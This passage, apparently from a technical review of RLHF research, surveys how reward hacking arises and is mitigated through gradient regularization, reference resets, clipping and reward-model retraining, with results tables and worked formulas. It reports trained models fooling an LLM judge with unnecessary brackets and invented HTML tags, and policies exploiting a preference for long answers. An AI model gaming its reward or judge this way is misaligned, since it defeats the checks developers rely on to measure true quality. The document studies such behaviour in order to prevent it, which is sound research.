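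In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case for a link between gradient size and exploitation. They argue that exploited rewards are often sharp peaks, where a small change to an output changes its reward a lot. A judge has such a peak if it rejects a wrong answer in plain formatting but accepts it in odd formatting.

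Their theory treats outputs as points in a continuous space, drawn from a Gaussian with a fixed spread. Penalizing the length of the gradient steers training toward flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the average reward. If the proxy reward is also smooth, flatness limits how often two similar outputs can get very different rewards. Finally, if the true reward changes only gradually from one output to the next, every such pair reveals an error in the proxy. Ackermann and colleagues prove that

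excess Bradley-Terry loss ≥ 2 × (σ(K) − σ(D))² × P.

The excess loss is the proxy's loss on the policy's own outputs minus the true reward's loss on the same outputs. P is the share of output pairs that are similar but differ in proxy reward by more than K. D is the largest difference in true reward that such similar outputs can have, and it must be below K. If 10% of pairs are similar but differ in proxy reward by more than 3 (P = 0.1, K = 3), and the true rewards of similar outputs differ by at most 0.5 (D = 0.5), the excess loss is at least 0.022.

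Sharp pairs prove that the proxy is wrong, but a proxy without them can still be wrong, because a reward model can overrate a broad, flat region, such as all long answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing the gradient could even cause exploitation in that case. The inequality's assumptions also fit text poorly. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts, and changing one digit can make a correct calculation wrong, so the true reward may also have sharp peaks.

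### What rising gradient norms indicate

In the first experiment, the researchers used GRPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgment, so they could measure the training reward's error on the policy's current outputs. They also used reference resets, which replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy every few hundred steps. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient norm, the training reward's error and the sharpness all fell. They measured sharpness as the largest drop in reward among 32 random changes to the parameters.

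Another experiment trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as judge. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the judge's scores rose while true accuracy peaked early and fell. This happened because the trained model had learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient norm increased as the exploitation began.

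*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports a related association in mathematics training, where gradient patterns identified exploitation from the earliest checkpoints, before it became dominant at around step 20.

Exploitation can itself enlarge the gradient. As with pass rates, advantages that aren't divided by the standard deviation are largest on average when half of the outputs use a trick, and they vanish when all do. The gradient norm should therefore rise as the trick spreads and fall once every output uses it, which is when exploitation is at its worst, so a low norm doesn't rule out exploitation. A high norm may only mean that the model is learning quickly, since a useful skill that spread equally fast would produce the same rise.

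The norm of a batch gradient depends on both the slope of the average reward and sampling noise. Ackermann and colleagues did not separate the two, so their measurements can't show that the noise grew or became heavy-tailed.

### Two explanations for reference resets

Reference resets raised the win rate against reference summaries in three of four models, as judged by the larger reward model.

| Model | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
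|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, the best policy after k rounds of resets is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty k times weaker. In practice, resets did better than either a weaker penalty or one that weakened on the same schedule. At about the same proxy reward, the policy trained with resets scored much higher under the larger reward model. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that resets work because they give training time to settle into flat regions, where the reward model is more accurate.

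Another theory explains the benefit of resets without relying on reward errors or gradient noise. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that REINFORCE can make the best response exponentially unlikely even while the average reward rises. The proof uses exact gradients, a reward between 0 and 1, and a starting model that gives the best response a probability of at least one in six.

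For example, this can begin when three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. The exact gradient for each response's score is its probability times its advantage, so the common second response gains faster than the rarer best one. After one step of size 1, the second response's probability rises from 60% to 66.6%, while the best response's falls from 10% to 9.8%.

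A KL penalty toward the original model has to be weak for the policy to improve much, so it does not solve the problem. With resets, the penalty can be strong at every stage, since each stage needs only a small improvement. This may explain why resets speed up training, but it explains less well why the policy scored higher on the larger reward model at a similar proxy reward, because Huang and colleagues consider only one reward.

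### Penalizing the gradient

Gradient regularization penalizes the squared length of the gradient directly. At each step, the program computes the gradient g₁ of the loss, moves the parameters by a small amount ε × g₁, computes the gradient g₂ there, and restores the parameters. The update then uses

g₁ + γ × (g₂ − g₁) / ε,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Unlike norm clipping, this changes the direction of the step. Suppose two parameters both have a gradient of 1. The first gradient stays constant as the reward rises, while the second grows by 500 per unit of movement toward higher reward, as it might at the foot of a sharp peak. With γ = 0.001, the update components are 1 and 0.5, so the step points less toward the peak. Norm clipping at a threshold of 1 would shrink both components to 0.71.

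Ackermann and colleagues compared this method with a KL penalty in two settings. The first was AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, for which GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the preference labels and the final judgments. The second was a set of mathematics problems, and the other columns give true accuracy on these after training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge.

| Training | AlpacaFarm win rate, 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | Math accuracy, 0.5B | 1.5B |
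|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty on AlpacaFarm but not on the mathematics problems, so a better KL coefficient might narrow the large gap there. They ran the whole AlpacaFarm procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gradient regularization did best in two runs, and resets did best in the third, which had the most accurate reward model.

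This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened on the gradient and exploitation decreased. In a separate summarization experiment, the reward model's error on the policy's outputs was also smaller with stronger regularization. With a strong enough penalty, the error fell below its starting value, which the researchers did not see with a KL penalty or resets.

The mechanism is still uncertain. Gradient regularization also helped when a program checked the answers, raising the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2%, so some of its benefit may have little to do with a faulty judge. Another reason for doubt is an ablation on summaries. In principle, computing g₂ requires sampling new outputs after moving the parameters, but this gave a win rate of at most 53.0% across four penalty strengths, while reusing the old outputs reached 58.4%. Ackermann and colleagues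 attribute the difference to the extra variance from new samples, but they ran each setting only once.

None of this tests whether noise causes exploitation. Larger batches would reduce the noise without changing the reward or its slope, so exploitation should decrease if noise is the cause. No one appears to have compared batch sizes to check this.

### Why clipping does not change what the reward favors

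Ackermann and colleagues clipped the gradient norm at 1 in all their GRPO runs, including the one where true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. They also made only one update per batch, so ratio clipping could not have had any effect.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a formula that helps explain why clipping didn't help. Considered on its own, an output with advantage A changes in log-probability after a small step by about

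η × A × ‖∇ log π‖²,

where η is the learning rate. The other factors can't be negative, so the sign of the advantage decides whether the output becomes more or less likely. Norm clipping multiplies the whole step by a positive number. If the reward model overrates a bad response enough to give it a positive advantage, the response still becomes more likely, only more slowly. A KL penalty or gradient regularization, by contrast, changes the objective, so training can settle on a different policy.

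Ono and colleagues propose a method that targets the sign of an output's advantage. It estimates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip that sign. This amount, called the radius, is the size of the advantage divided by the distance between the output's features (the numbers that the last layer takes as input) and the group's average features. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is a tolerance. With ε = 0.04, an advantage of 0.5 keeps 84% of its size if the feature distance is 2, but only 20% if the distance is 10. If the radius is smaller than ε, the multiplier is negative and the update reverses direction. On summaries and general instructions, the method had the highest win rate in most settings, as judged by a stronger reward model. Two outputs with equal advantages can therefore differ in how reliable those advantages are, and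 gradient length alone does not capture this difference.

Some kinds of clipping can reduce reward exploitation as well as slow training. Capping the reward limits how much the policy can gain. In the example with a tail of 1/t², with a cap of 10, shifting 0.1% of outputs into the extreme tail adds less than 0.01 to the average reward, instead of 2,000. The cap doesn't correct reward errors below it, such as a modest preference for long answers. Per-example clipping can also reduce the influence of a rare exploit with a very large gradient, but not of one that most outputs already use.

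Ratio clipping may delay exploitation by limiting how far the policy moves on each batch. Wang and colleagues attribute over-optimization of the reward in image generators partly to biased probability ratios, which let overconfident positive updates escape the clip. The form of the limit may matter too. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) replaced ratio clipping with a quadratic penalty on changes in the policy and found that models were less prone to exploit the reward by writing long answers.

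The clearest benefit of ratio clipping is stability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained without clipping, its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 when the gradients exploded. Huang and colleagues reach a compatible theoretical conclusion that clipping limits the number of samples needed when probability ratios are large but does not directly improve optimization.

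### When developers retrain the reward model

Developers often try to correct exploitation by collecting new comparisons of the policy's outputs and retraining the reward model on them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this loop can reinforce the errors it is meant to remove. They split the policy gradient into a part that raises true quality and a "hacking gradient" that raises the reward model's error. The optimizer receives only the sum of the two, so the policy moves toward outputs that the reward model overrates. By the time retraining corrects one error, the policy may have moved on to another.

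The policy's outputs also determine what the reward model learns next, an effect that the usual gradient ignores. Gauthier and colleagues derive the missing term. In a simplified version, where the reward model learns a numerical quality score, the term adds to each output's reward

−(predicted reward − true quality) × ‖∇r‖²,

where ∇r is the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the reward of overrated outputs and raises that of underrated ones. A penalty on gradient length alone would not distinguish between them.

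One of their simulations shows exploitation without sampling noise. The policy is a fixed list of 50 numbers, and true quality depends on only the first 3. With a linear reward model and ordinary retraining, training increasingly raised the reward through the other 47 numbers, and true quality fell. With the correction, the policy ended close to the best possible output.

They also tested the idea on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, over 500 rounds in which the policy learned from the best of eight candidate answers. On a test of truthfulness, the corrected model won 63.2% of its non-tied comparisons with the ordinary one. That version needed access to the true preferences, which developers don't have. A version that instead estimated the reward model's errors from its recent changes won 54.6%. The theory assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum and curves upward in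 every direction, but in a small neural network the researchers found that the loss curved downward in some directions at all 81 checkpoints they examined.

In the same small network, better reward models removed most of the problem without any correction to the policy's gradient. Widening the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Retraining on all past data instead of only the most recent samples also let the policy approach the true optimum.
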